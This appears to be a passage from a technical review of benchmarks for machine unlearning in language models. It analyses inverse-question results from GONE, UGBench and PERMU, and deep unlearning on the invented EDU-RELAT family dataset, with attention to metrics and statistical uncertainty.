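The score can't by itself distinguish real erasure from refusal, although Dahal and colleagues say it can. A refusal contains none of the correct words, so it counts as zero recall. In-context unlearning, which only tells the model to refuse, would lower the score on LLaMA by 0.77 with equal weights, compared with 0.80 for NEDS.

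### Counting fact by fact

Averages for the two directions also don't show whether the model lost both directions of the same facts. On LLaMA, NPO had a forward efficacy of 0.635 and an inverse efficacy of 0.209. Suppose for simplicity that both figures cover the same facts and that each answer is either right or wrong. Of the facts the model could no longer answer forwards, it could then have lost the inverse for anywhere from none to a third (0.209 / 0.635 = 0.33). If none, the model lost inverse answers only on facts it could still answer forwards, which would look like random damage. If a third, forgetting one direction may have helped to remove the other.

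To find out, a researcher would start with the facts that the model could answer in both directions before unlearning. They would sort these facts into four groups, according to whether the model still gives the forward answer after unlearning and whether it still gives the inverse. They would then calculate how often the inverse answer survives among the facts whose forward answer is lost. For gradient ascent on Mistral, the averages already imply a minimum for one group. On the same simplifying assumption, at least 66 per cent of all the facts must have lost the forward answer and kept the inverse.

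### Refusals and gibberish

A zero for recall can mean that the model refused, gave a wrong answer, or produced nonsense. Dahal and colleagues count refusals with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. On LLaMA, in-context unlearning had a refusal rate of 0.715, so most of its apparent forgetting came from following the instruction to refuse. This may also explain its locality of 0.273, because the instruction applies to anything about the target. If the target is the film, that includes the retain questions about the same film.

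On Mistral, the refusal rate for the same method was only 0.077, yet forward efficacy was 0.981. Either Mistral gave wrong answers instead of refusing or it refused in words that the program did not recognise. The published rates also cover all questions together, so we can't tell from them how many inverse answers were refusals.

Jin and colleagues used full fine-tuning to train LLaMA-3 to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about a person. Recall on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4 per cent, but on fill-in-the-blank sentences it fell only from 85.9 to 72.7 per cent. The model had learned to refuse questions but retained most of the knowledge.

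A refusal rate of zero, like that of NEDS, doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because a model can retain a fact and still give a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO tend to produce a wrong answer where refusal training produces a refusal.

Gibberish is easier to detect. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of a model that answered every question with "always always always" after gradient ascent and so received a perfect forgetting score. A locality score would reveal the problem, because the model gave the same response to questions it was supposed to answer. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports the share of empty, very short or repetitive outputs alongside word overlap, and an inverse test could also report this share. This objection doesn't apply to the GONE result for gradient ascent on Mistral, because the model still answered both the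 inverse and the retain questions.

### How much 110 questions can show

Small differences between inverse scores could easily be chance. If each answer is right or wrong and the questions are independent, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 0.7 on 110 questions, the standard error is about 0.04. Partial credit would make it somewhat smaller, and questions about related facts would make it larger. On LLaMA, NEDS scored 0.725 on the inverse questions and in-context unlearning scored 0.679. This difference, equivalent to five questions, is not clear evidence that either method removes more.

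NPO's lead over NEDS on Mistral is better supported. The difference is 0.168, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the two scores are independent. Both scores come from the same questions, so comparing them question by question would give a more precise estimate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that question-and-answer tests of language models usually come without error bars, and the GONE scores also lack them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for calculating them when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is slight at a score near 0.7, where a method designed for small samples gives nearly the same range, but serious at a score of 1.000, where the formula gives an error of zero. Even if a perfect forward score came from 254 questions, the number in one of Dahal and colleagues' analyses, the true leak rate could still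 be about 1 per cent.

### Whether the questions test the inverse

A more basic problem is that a model may not need the forgotten fact to answer an inverse question. The template gives DeepSeek-V3 the triple and a description of the entity, lets the question refer to that description, and does not require the question to mention the tail. A model could answer "Which winner of Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry was born in Warsaw?" from the prizes alone, and could identify Jaws from the year and the shark.

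The choice of relations makes such clues hard to avoid. Of the seven, only "capital" gives an inverse question that has a single answer without added detail. For the other six, the question writer has to add something to single out the head, and the model being tested could use that detail to find the answer.

The model may answer correctly from the description even when unlearning has removed the inverse link, so a low inverse score can overstate how much of the link survives. This weakens the result for gradient ascent on Mistral, since some of the surviving answers may never have depended on the fact. If the description does not single out the head, the model may also give a different correct answer, which the scorer would count as forgetting.

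A high inverse score can also mean that the unlearning has gone too far. A model that has forgotten only where Curie was born should still be able to name the winner of those two prizes. If it can't, the unlearning has removed more than the birthplace, or has made the model avoid her name. Perfect targeted unlearning would therefore score below 1 on questions like these, by an unknown amount.

As a control, a researcher could ask each question without the tail before unlearning ("Which person won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry?") and drop those that the model still answers. Scoring the questions about capitals separately would also help, because they need no added description.

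Word overlap adds a smaller error. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) warns that a model can get a high ROUGE score by matching parts of the answer that have nothing to do with the fact. The answers in GONE are short, so this mainly affects names that contain common words. If the correct answer is "The Shining" and the model says "The Birds", its recall is 50 per cent because "The" matches.

### Answer probabilities that stay high

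Dahal and colleagues also measured answer probabilities on LLaMA, and these are hard to reconcile with the scores from generated answers. After NEDS, the model answered none of the forward questions correctly, yet its average answer probability on those questions was 0.786, down from 0.943. On the inverse questions, it was 0.760, down from 0.920.

If 0.786 is the average probability of the correct answer, it can hardly be consistent with a NEDS of 1.000. If every answer were a single token, at least 57 per cent of the correct answers would need a probability above one half for the average to reach 0.786. A model that always writes the most likely token would then give those answers, so NEDS could not be 1.000.

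*Opt-Out* (2024) gives the usual definition of length-adjusted probability, $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. "Spielberg" is easy to predict after "Steven", so a long name can have a high adjusted probability even if the model would never have started to generate it.

The reported probability may instead measure how confident the model was in whatever it wrote. Gradient ascent uses a loss designed to lower the probability of the correct answer, but the reported probability on the forward questions rose from 0.943 to 0.995.

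The probabilities may also come from a different training run. In a separate test, Dahal and colleagues replaced some of the neighbours that NEDS anchors with random entities. With all the neighbours correct, forward efficacy on LLaMA was 0.062, slightly lower than the untouched model's 0.074 in the main results. That version of NEDS had forgotten almost nothing, so high answer probabilities would not be surprising in a model like it.

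The results on inverse questions also look different when measured by probability. Probabilities fell by 0.157 on the forward questions and 0.160 on the inverse ones, as if NEDS had suppressed both directions equally. Dahal and colleagues also compare the forget and retain questions by the difference in their log-probabilities, and say that NEDS is the only method for which this gap is wider on inverse questions than on forward ones. In their figures, it is also wider for NPO (0.034 against 0.022). For NEDS, the gap is 0.112 on inverse questions and 0.079 on forward ones, but most of that difference existed before unlearning. During unlearning, the gap increased by 0.119 on inverse questions and 0.113 on forward ones.

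Answer probability can be a better measure than ROUGE. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested how well various measures separate 30 models trained on a forget set from 30 trained without it. Answer probability scored 0.816 and ROUGE 0.722, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Dahal and colleagues conclude from the generated answers that NEDS removes knowledge rather than hiding it. The evidence is too inconsistent to support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the facts are still in the weights either. The generated answers show that the unlearned models stopped giving many correct answers, and that the effect on inverse questions varied a great deal between methods and models.

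It would also help to measure, on the same trained model, the probability of the correct head's first token on each inverse question before and after unlearning. Using only the first token avoids the problem of names that are easy to complete. Another useful test would be to sample many answers to each question instead of taking only the most likely one, because an inverse answer that is never the most likely might still appear among the first twenty samples. *Leak@$k$* (2025) argues that most evaluations skip this step, and that the chance of a leak grows as someone repeats the question.

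## Inverse questions about facts taught by fine-tuning

Teaching a small model a few hundred facts takes little computation, and so does teaching a second copy the same facts with some left out. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, UGBench (released in February 2025 and revised that May and October), around comparing the two models. It includes inverse questions, and the second copy provides a pass mark for them. GONE has no such pass mark.

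### The unlearning scope

Wang and colleagues use the fact that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles as their running example. The unlearning scope for this fact excludes unrelated questions, such as who wrote *Jane Eyre*. They place the reversed question just inside the scope's boundary, where a method that tries to protect other knowledge is likely to leave its answer intact.

UGBench tests rewordings on TOFU and on questions about the Harry Potter books. For logically related questions it uses ZsRE, a set of questions about real people and things that researchers often use to test knowledge editing. It has three tests of this kind:

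| Test | Example | Facts to forget | Facts to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | Who is the father of Prince William? | 96 | 289 |
| Replaced subject | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | 73 | 220 |
| One-hop reasoning | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? | 259 | 778 |

The replaced-subject and one-hop questions both start from Charles, so only the reversed question tests the other direction. Each test uses its own set of facts, which may partly explain differences in the results.

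### A copy that never saw the facts

Wang and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the ZsRE data for ten passes, so that it learns both the facts to forget and the facts to retain. They then apply an unlearning method to the first group for five passes. Separately, they fine-tune another copy of the original model on the retain set alone. This copy is the retrained reference. As a formula, the aim of matching it is

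$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[m(f_{\theta_u}(x))\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[m(f_{\theta_r}(x))\right]} \approx 1,$$

where $f_{\theta_u}$ is the unlearned model, $f_{\theta_r}$ is the reference and $m$ is a score such as ROUGE. The same ratio works for inverse questions.

The reference can use the same clues that made GONE's inverse scores hard to interpret. The pass mark therefore already includes whatever the reference gains from those clues, from lucky guesses and from partly matching words, and only the excess over that mark counts against the unlearning method.

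It also gives a standard for side effects. Wang and colleagues measure *model utility*, which combines scores on the retain set with scores on general questions about real authors and the world. An unlearned model should have about the same utility as the reference, since removing the facts doesn't require losing anything else.

### Scores on the inverse questions

Nine of the thirteen methods in UGBench are variants of gradient ascent, refusal training (the benchmark's version of DPO) and NPO. Each of these three runs alone, with further training on the retain set, or with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. The other four methods are task vectors, the Harry Potter method, in-context unlearning and ULD. ULD trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts a fraction of the assistant's score for each word from the main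 model's score.

The ZsRE results in the May version come from Phi-1.3B. The selected scores below, in per cent, are for correct answers, so a lower score means the model has forgotten more. The target is the reference score, not zero.

| Model | Inverse, ROUGE | Inverse, probability | Replaced subject, ROUGE | One-hop, ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 50.43 | 17.04 | 50.43 | 49.09 |
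| In-context unlearning | 87.23 | 77.92 | 64.84 | 81.70 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.46 | 69.92 | 92.35 | 98.76 |
| Refusal training | 82.54 | 63.80 | 96.46 | 98.58 |
| NPO | 85.28 | 68.92 | 92.12 | 99.25 |
| Task vectors | 96.19 | 83.95 | 85.87 | 98.50 |
| Harry Potter method | 96.76 | 86.34 | 91.44 | 99.36 |
| ULD | 85.62 | 54.75 | 96.69 | 91.23 |

All thirteen methods left the model far above the reference on the inverse questions. ROUGE ranged from 81.76, for refusal training combined with training on the retain set, to 96.76. For gradient ascent, the ratio that should be close to 1 is 1.67 when calculated from ROUGE and 4.10 from probability.

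ULD shows why both measures are useful. It had the lowest probability for the right answers of the thirteen methods, but its ROUGE score was about the same as NPO's. ULD made the right answers much less likely, but they usually remained the most likely answers.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than their gap from the reference. With 96 questions, each marked right or wrong, a score near 85 has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so gradient ascent, refusal training and NPO are too close to rank. But the 34-point gap between gradient ascent and the reference is more than five times its standard error. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not the effect of having only 96 questions.

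To calculate how much of the inverse a method removed, one also needs the score before unlearning, which the ZsRE results leave out. It can be estimated. If the Harry Potter method did not improve the model's inverse answers, the earlier score was at least 96.76, and it can't have been above 100. The share of the necessary forgetting that took place is

$$G = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{reference}}},$$

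where $S$ is the ROUGE score. For gradient ascent this comes to between 27 and 31 per cent.

The exact pass mark is uncertain, however, because the reference's results for the inverse and replaced-subject tests are identical to two decimal places on all five measures, even though the two tests use different facts. One set is probably a copy of the other, and the inverse set may be the copy. The reference's ROUGE was 49.09 on the one-hop test and 44.61 on the Harry Potter questions, so its true inverse score is unlikely to be very far from 50. The reported score would have to be wrong by more than 30 points for gradient ascent to have passed.

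### Why the reference still scores 50

The reference model was not fine-tuned on the 96 facts, but Phi-1.3B may have learned some of them in pretraining because they are about the real world. Fine-tuning it on other facts would not remove those.

Partial credit probably also contributes, since "Prince Philip" would earn half marks where the right answer is "Prince Charles". Fine-tuning on the retain set teaches the model what kind of short answer to give, which makes such partial matches more common. In TOFU, the reference model scored about 40 on authors who don't exist, which gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The effect is probably larger there because TOFU's answers are full sentences, which share more words by chance than short ZsRE answers do.

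The reference's probability is 17, so confident recall probably accounts for only a modest part of its score of 50. Testing Phi-1.3B on the same questions before any fine-tuning would help show how much of the score comes from prior knowledge and how much from learning the form of the answers.

The source of the 50 matters to anyone who wants the facts removed entirely. Matching UGBench's reference can show that an unlearned model has lost what fine-tuning taught it, but the model may still name the father of Prince William because it learned this in pretraining. It would then meet the retraining standard but not the scope standard.

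### Whether fine-tuning included the inverse questions

Wang and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the models on "the respective dataset". They don't specify whether the ZsRE data included the inverse questions or only the forward ones, and this difference changes what the test measures.

The unlearned models scored between 82 and 97 on inverse questions, while the reference scored 50. The model had probably been trained on inverse questions as well as forward ones. Experiments on the reversal curse suggest that training only on forward questions would hardly have improved its inverse answers, so its inverse score should have stayed close to 50.

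The one-hop results support the same conclusion. A model with 1.3 billion parameters still scored 99.36 on questions that require combining two facts, while the reference scored about 49. Few models of this size could reach that score by reasoning from facts learned separately, but they could easily reach it after ten passes over the same questions and answers.

If the models were trained on the inverse questions, they knew the inverse before unlearning, so the test avoids one of the usual problems. A famous fact that a model has read in both orders is a similar case. If the inverse survived, that would mean training against one statement of a fact leaves a separately learned statement mostly intact. It would not show what happens to an inverse that the model inferred.

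The pass mark would also be more demanding than it appears, because the unlearning methods would use only the forward questions, while the reference model would have been trained on neither direction. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, the methods would have a partial forget set, and the reference would be a model trained without any example of the concept. A second reference model, trained on the retain set plus the inverse questions about the 96 facts but not the forward ones, could show how much this matters. An unlearned model that matched this second reference would have removed exactly the targeted material, and its surviving inverse answers would be correct under the retraining standard.

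### Whether the models forgot the forward facts

A high inverse score is evidence of one-directional forgetting only if the model has lost the forward answers. Wang and colleagues report inverse scores for 96 facts but no forward scores for the same facts. If forward ROUGE was 55 after gradient ascent, the removal succeeded and most of the inverse answers survived it, but if forward ROUGE was 84, the inverse score is high because gradient ascent removed little in either direction.

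Their other results make it quite likely that forward forgetting was weak. On the Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent left Phi-1.3B with a ROUGE score of 77.08 on the questions it had trained on, against 44.61 for the reference. Across the thirteen methods, scores ranged from 69 to 88. LLaMA2-7B forgot even less. It scored 87 to 100 on the trained questions, against a reference of 44, and slightly lower on reworded questions, at 84 to 98. In that experiment, unlearning failed on reworded questions mostly because it had also failed on the trained ones.

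The mild forgetting is partly a result of the experiment's design. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that all methods kept comparable utility, which rules out settings that remove the facts but greatly reduce utility. Training was also brief. Each weight update used four batches of eight examples, so five passes over 96 facts amount to about 15 updates. By contrast, gradient ascent on Mistral in the GONE experiments removed nearly all the forward answers.

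The replaced-subject test can serve as a rough substitute for the missing forward scores, because its questions are in the forward direction. If reversing a question made a forgotten fact easier to recover, inverse scores should be higher than replaced-subject scores. They were lower for ten of the thirteen methods. Gradient ascent left ROUGE at 92.35 with the subject replaced and at 84.46 on the inverse. The exceptions were in-context unlearning, task vectors and the Harry Potter method. The comparison is imperfect, because the two tests use different facts and Wang and colleagues ran the unlearning separately for each, but it shows no sign that the inverse was unusually resistant to unlearning.

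A later experiment compares scores on direct and related questions, which the inverse test does not, though its related questions are only one-hop. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, and then applied eight unlearning methods. ROUGE fell to between 56 and 63 on the forget questions but only to between 72 and 76 on the one-hop questions. For each method, the one-hop score was 13 to 18 points higher. They also mention a gap of 23.77 points for LLaMA2-7B. Reporting both direct and inverse scores for the 96 reversed facts would show whether the two directions also differ after unlearning.

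### PERMU

Wang and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PERMU, which is meant to make the model respond to the original question as it would if it could not identify the person in the question. Their example is "What sport does Lionel Messi play?"

PERMU begins by finding the words in the question to which the model is most sensitive. For each token $x$ it computes the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which measures how fast the loss changes when the token's internal vector changes, and forms the matrix

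$$H(x) = \nabla_x J^\top\, \nabla_x J.$$

The sensitivity score is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which equals the squared length of the gradient because $H$ is the outer product of the gradient with itself. PERMU adds random noise to the vectors of the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest scores.

The model then predicts the answer twice, once from the clean question $x$ and once from the noisy version $x'$. For the clean question, "soccer" has a probability of 0.83. For the noisy one, "soccer" falls below 0.01 and the most likely next word is "the", at 0.57, because the model can rely only on grammar and context. PERMU subtracts a fraction of the first distribution from the second:

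$$\tilde{p}(y) = p(y \mid x') - C\,p(y \mid x).$$

Wang and colleagues set $C$ to 0.1. Finally, they train the model to give the result when it reads the clean question, by minimising

$$-\sum_y \tilde{p}(y)\,\log q_\theta(y)$$

at each position in the answer, where $q_\theta$ is the model's prediction. They add ordinary training on the retain set to protect other knowledge.

In the Messi example, the target for "soccer" is about −0.08. A probability can't be negative, so if the formula is taken literally, this term works like weak gradient ascent and keeps pushing the word's probability down. The method also lowers the probability of "football", which was 0.12, and this is its advantage over a method that trains only against the recorded answer. The model being trained supplies both distributions. If the algorithm recomputes them during training, the push weakens as the old answer becomes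 less likely, much as it does in NPO.

A faster variant skips the sensitivity calculation and adds the noise to the subject's name. On ZsRE, subject words were on average 1.93 times as sensitive as other words, so the two versions often disturb the same tokens. The variant reduced the time for a training step from 156 seconds to 24.

| Method | Inverse, ROUGE | Inverse, probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
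| Retrained reference | 50.43 | 17.04 | 70.04 |
| Refusal training | 82.54 | 63.80 | 62.13 |
| PERMU, fast variant | 77.00 | 56.51 | 63.76 |
| PERMU | 73.95 | 55.34 | 62.54 |

Both versions of PERMU had lower ROUGE scores than any of the thirteen other methods, though ULD reached a slightly lower probability. By the estimate used earlier for gradient ascent, PERMU achieved about half of the necessary forgetting, and the fast variant between 43 and 46 per cent. *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models* (Parii, van Osch and Sun, 2025) describes PERMU as the state of the art for removing both direct and implicit knowledge, but on UGBench's inverse questions it still left a model about 24 points above one never taught the facts.

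It isn't obvious why PERMU should help with the inverse. Applied to the Prince Charles question, it disturbs the name "Charles" and lowers the probability of "William", but no step lowers the probability of "Charles" when the question names William. Refusal training had almost the same utility as PERMU, so loss of general ability doesn't explain the difference between them. That difference is only 8.6 points of ROUGE on 96 questions, though, and could be chance. One-hop ROUGE was also lower with PERMU (85.63) than with gradient ascent (98.76), so PERMU may cause more forgetting in every direction. Forward scores for the same facts would also settle this.

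Wang and colleagues also report that PERMU's replies were more fluent, as measured by the variety of two-word and three-word sequences in the output. On the forget questions in the reversed-relation data, with LLaMA2-7B, PERMU scored 1.00 and the other methods scored about 0.5. These scores are harder to interpret when the right answer is only a name, because longer or less direct replies would raise them even if the replies were no better.

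### Correct answers in the middle layers

To explain why unlearning generalised so poorly, Wang and colleagues looked at how an answer forms inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and one can convert the internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. The researchers tracked the rank of the answer's first key word from layer to layer in models that had undergone gradient ascent. One question from the Harry Potter set asks what the centaur Firenze calls a monstrous thing to do, and the answer is to slay a unicorn.

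In Wang and colleagues' examples, the correct word rose rapidly in rank in the middle layers and was still near the top in the final ones. With PERMU, it ranked lower throughout. They conclude that ordinary unlearning leaves the target fact in the middle layers, whereas PERMU stops the model from recalling it.

This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the models were still giving the answers. After gradient ascent, Phi-1.3B still scored 77 on the Harry Potter questions it was supposed to forget. A model that outputs "unicorn" has to arrive at the word in some layer, and Meng and colleagues had already found that the middle layers are important for recalling facts about a subject. Stronger evidence would be a question that the model now gets wrong, where the right answer appears in the middle layers and a later layer suppresses it.

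These examples also don't follow an inverse question through the layers. Running the same analysis on "Who is the father of Prince William?" would show in which layers "Charles" rises and whether unlearning the forward question changes that. If the rise were the same before and after unlearning, the method would have left the link from William to Charles unchanged. If "Charles" rose less but still came first, the method would have weakened the link without removing it, which a score based only on the final answer can't detect.

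## Removing the facts that imply the forgotten one

GONE and UGBench test a model on particular questions. A model could pass all of them and still retain enough other facts for somebody to work out the forgotten one. Suppose unlearning has removed the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, in both directions. If the model still outputs that Wyatt's father and Camila's husband are both Xavier Ross, most people would conclude that Wyatt is her child.

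Wu and colleagues, who invented this family, call unlearning *superficial* if the target fact is gone but still follows from what the model retains, and *deep* if it no longer follows. This adds a *non-deducibility standard* to the retraining, information and scope standards. GONE's multi-step questions typically use the forgotten fact as a step toward another fact, whereas here the reasoning starts from retained facts and ends at the forgotten one.

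### The definition

Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model knew before unlearning and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of logical rules. The *deductive closure* $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ contains those facts and everything that follows from them. To compute it, one applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. If a method $\mathcal{A}$ removes the facts $U_k^{\mathcal{A}} \subseteq \mathcal{K}$ while trying to forget a target $k$, it has deeply unlearned $k$ when

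$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U_k^{\mathcal{A}}, \mathcal{R}).$$

Retaining the inverse is the simplest way for a model to fail this test, because a rule with only one premise can derive the target from it. If the model still knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, the rule (B, mother, A) → (A, child, B) recovers the target, that Wyatt is Camila's child. So under this standard, a model must forget the inverse whenever the inverse implies the target.

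This rule does not hold in reverse. If the target were "Wyatt's mother is Camila", the model could keep "Camila's child is Wyatt", unless it also stored the fact that Wyatt's father is somebody else.

A model that forgot everything would meet the definition too. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a *minimal deep unlearning set* $U_k^*$. Removing the whole set makes the target impossible to deduce, and removing only part of it does not:

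$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U_k^*, \mathcal{R}), \qquad k \in \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R}) \ \text{ for every } U \subsetneq U_k^*.$$

"Minimal" here means the set contains no unnecessary facts. It may not be the smallest set that works, and one target can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

### Camila, Wyatt and Xavier

Suppose a model knows four facts:

| Label | Fact | Role |
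|---|---|---|
| $t$ | (Camila, child, Wyatt) | target |
| $m$ | (Wyatt, mother, Camila) | inverse |
| $f$ | (Wyatt, father, Xavier) | premise |
| $h$ | (Camila, husband, Xavier) | premise |

There are two rules:

(B, mother, A) → (A, child, B)

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

Unlearning the target $t$ requires removing both $t$ and $m$, which implies $t$ on its own. The facts $f$ and $h$ imply $t$ only together, so removing either one is enough. The minimal sets to remove are therefore $\{t, m, f\}$ and $\{t, m, h\}$.

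If we add a fifth fact $w$, that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a rule that turns "wife" into "husband", removing $h$ no longer helps by itself, because $w$ implies it. The second minimal set grows to $\{t, m, h, w\}$. The first stays the same, since the marriage doesn't imply the target once the model has forgotten who Wyatt's father is. Inverses can therefore restore supporting facts as well as the target.

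### Recall and accuracy

Wu and colleagues use two scores. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that a method removed, measured on whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

$$\mathrm{Recall} = \max_{U_k^*} \frac{|U_k^{\mathcal{A}} \cap U_k^*|}{|U_k^*|}.$$

This measure differs from the ROUGE-L recall in the earlier tests, where a high score meant that the model still knew the answer. In the four-fact example, a method that removes only the target scores 1/3. It scores 2/3 if it also removes the inverse, and 1 if it then removes the father fact or the husband fact.

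*Accuracy* is the share of the other facts that the model keeps. If $M$ is the minimal set that gave the recall score, accuracy is one minus the share of facts outside $M$ that the method removed needlessly:

$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|U_k^{\mathcal{A}} \setminus M|}{|\mathcal{K} \setminus M|}.$$

Removing all four facts gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because the model loses the one fact it could have kept. In a knowledge base of 700 facts, removing one fact too many would barely lower accuracy, since the model would lose only one of the 697 facts it could have kept.

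A method has deeply unlearned the target exactly when its recall is 1, so any lower score means that the target still follows from the retained facts. If a method has deeply unlearned the target, we can restore the removed facts one at a time, skipping any that would make the target deducible again. The facts still removed at the end form a minimal set, and the method removed all of them, so its recall is 1. Conversely, if a method has removed a whole minimal set, removing more facts can't make the target deducible again.

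A method can therefore have high recall and still leave the target deducible. In the version with five facts, a method that removes $t$, $m$ and $h$ scores 3/4, but the wife fact and the father fact still imply the target. Recall also gives the target the same weight as every other fact in the set. A model that lost $m$ and $f$ but still answered the target question directly would score 2/3, the same as one that lost the target and its inverse.

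### How the minimal sets are found

Computing recall exactly requires comparing the removed facts with every minimal set, and there can be very many. A target with ten two-premise derivations that share no facts has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal sets, one for each way of choosing one premise from every pair. Wu and colleagues note that finding the best set can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Checking whether the target is still deducible is much easier because it requires computing the closure only once, so the search for the best set is needed only for partial scores.

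Wu and colleagues approximate it with a random search, which starts with a list that contains only the target. For each fact on the list, the search finds every way the rules could derive it. If none of the premises in a derivation is marked for removal yet, the search marks one at random and adds it to the list. Once the search has processed every fact on the list, every derivation of a marked fact has at least one marked premise, so the rules can't derive any marked fact from the unmarked ones.

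The resulting set may be larger than necessary. Suppose the target follows from $a$ and $b$ together, and also from $b$ and $c$. The search might mark $a$ to block the first derivation and then $b$ to block the second, although $b$ blocks both. A pruning step therefore goes through the marked facts in random order and puts back each one that doesn't make the target derivable again. In this case it could put back $a$.

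Repeating the procedure with different random choices gives different minimal sets. Repeated runs found between 6 and 17 sets for more than half of the facts in Wu and colleagues' dataset. They may miss some sets, so the measured recall can be lower than the exact value but never higher.

### The invented families

Wu and colleagues first looked for suitable facts in real knowledge bases, but found these too incomplete. In their example, a knowledge base might list country B as a neighbour of country A but omit the inverse, that A is a neighbour of B. They also struggled to find the right prompt for checking whether a model knew a given fact.

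The EDU-RELAT dataset describes 100 fictional people in a family network of four generations. It has 400 family facts, which use 11 relations such as mother, husband and niece, and 300 biographical facts, which give birth years, birthplaces and jobs. It also has 48 rules, all about family relations.

They then fine-tuned four open models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, on these facts in question-and-answer form until the models had memorised them. They chose five facts for each family relation as targets, 55 in all, and each test was to forget just one of them. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and the Harry Potter method, all of which trained against the target alone, without information about which other facts implied it.

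Each method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of training steps. A higher setting tends to raise recall and lower accuracy, so Wu and colleagues report how much accuracy is left once recall reaches 0.8:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Harry Potter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
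| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which still lost about 160 of the roughly 700 other facts when forgetting one. Results were similar on the reverse measure, recall while accuracy is at least 0.8. Gradient ascent reached 0.75 on Llama2-7b and 0.73 on Llama3-8b, NPO reached 0.70 and 0.44, and task vectors reached 0.58 and 0.48.

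For superficial unlearning, gradient ascent could make the models forget the target itself without a significant loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning is much harder because it must also remove supporting facts, and unlearning a single target in this dataset can require removing more than ten facts.

A threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. If the minimal set has ten facts, a method can reach the threshold while leaving two in the model, and the target can still be deduced. The threshold requires removing every fact only when the set has four or fewer. Truly deep unlearning therefore probably damages the model more than these figures indicate.

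These results come from the 2024 version of the study. Wu and colleagues have since extended it with a measure called Success-DU, a dataset called Eval-DU, and real facts from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-step questions built to test knowledge editing.

### How much accuracy deep unlearning has to cost

A rough calculation suggests that most of the lost accuracy was avoidable. Each of the 400 family facts names two people, so each person appears in eight of them on average. Both people named in the conclusion also appear in the premises in every rule that Wu and colleagues print for the "child" relation. If the other rules follow the same pattern, nobody can deduce a fact about Wyatt without starting from at least one fact about Wyatt.

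Removing every family fact that mentions Wyatt would therefore be enough. For an average person that means eight facts, which gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of about 0.99. This solution is crude because it erases Wyatt's whole family to hide one parent, but it damages the rest of the knowledge base far less than gradient ascent did. The poor results come from using an imprecise method on the target alone, and they don't show that deep unlearning inherently requires extensive damage to other knowledge. This experiment did not test whether an existing method could remove eight chosen facts and leave the others intact.

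### Which facts were lost

The losses were concentrated in the family facts. On both Llama models, when gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8, accuracy was above 0.8 on the biographical facts but only about 0.6 on the family facts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the family facts being closer to the targets, which are also family facts.

The form of the questions suggests another explanation. To check whether a model knows (Reid Perry, father, Richard Perry), Wu and colleagues ask "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" and expect "Father". The target question about Camila would be "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?", with the answer "Child". Gradient ascent makes "Child" a less likely answer to questions of this form, and "Child" is also the right answer to every other "child" question in the dataset. The model would then get some "child" questions about unrelated families wrong too,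 even if it had not learned how the facts depend on each other.

The losses don't seem to be entirely random, though. Suppose a method removed the target and 40 per cent of the other family facts by chance. Average recall would be 0.46 for a given minimal set of ten facts and 0.6 for a set of three. The best of several sets would score higher, but probably not high enough to explain a recall of 0.8 in most cases. A researcher could test this by deleting the same number of family facts at random many times and comparing the recall.

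The question format also limits what the experiment can show about inverses. Each question gives both names and asks only for the relation, so it is neither a forward nor an inverse question. The inverse of the target becomes "Who is Camila Flores to Wyatt Ross?", with the answer "Mother", and the model never has to produce a name. The reversal curse is mainly a failure to produce the right name, so it might not appear here. The models had also learned the target and its inverse separately in fine-tuning. The experiment measures whether the effect of training against one statement spreads to others that the model learned alongside it.

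Wu and colleagues report recall over whole minimal sets, but not how often a one-premise inverse survived. They could calculate this from the same runs by checking, for each target with such an inverse, whether the model lost both facts. This would be the most direct link between their experiment and tests like GONE.
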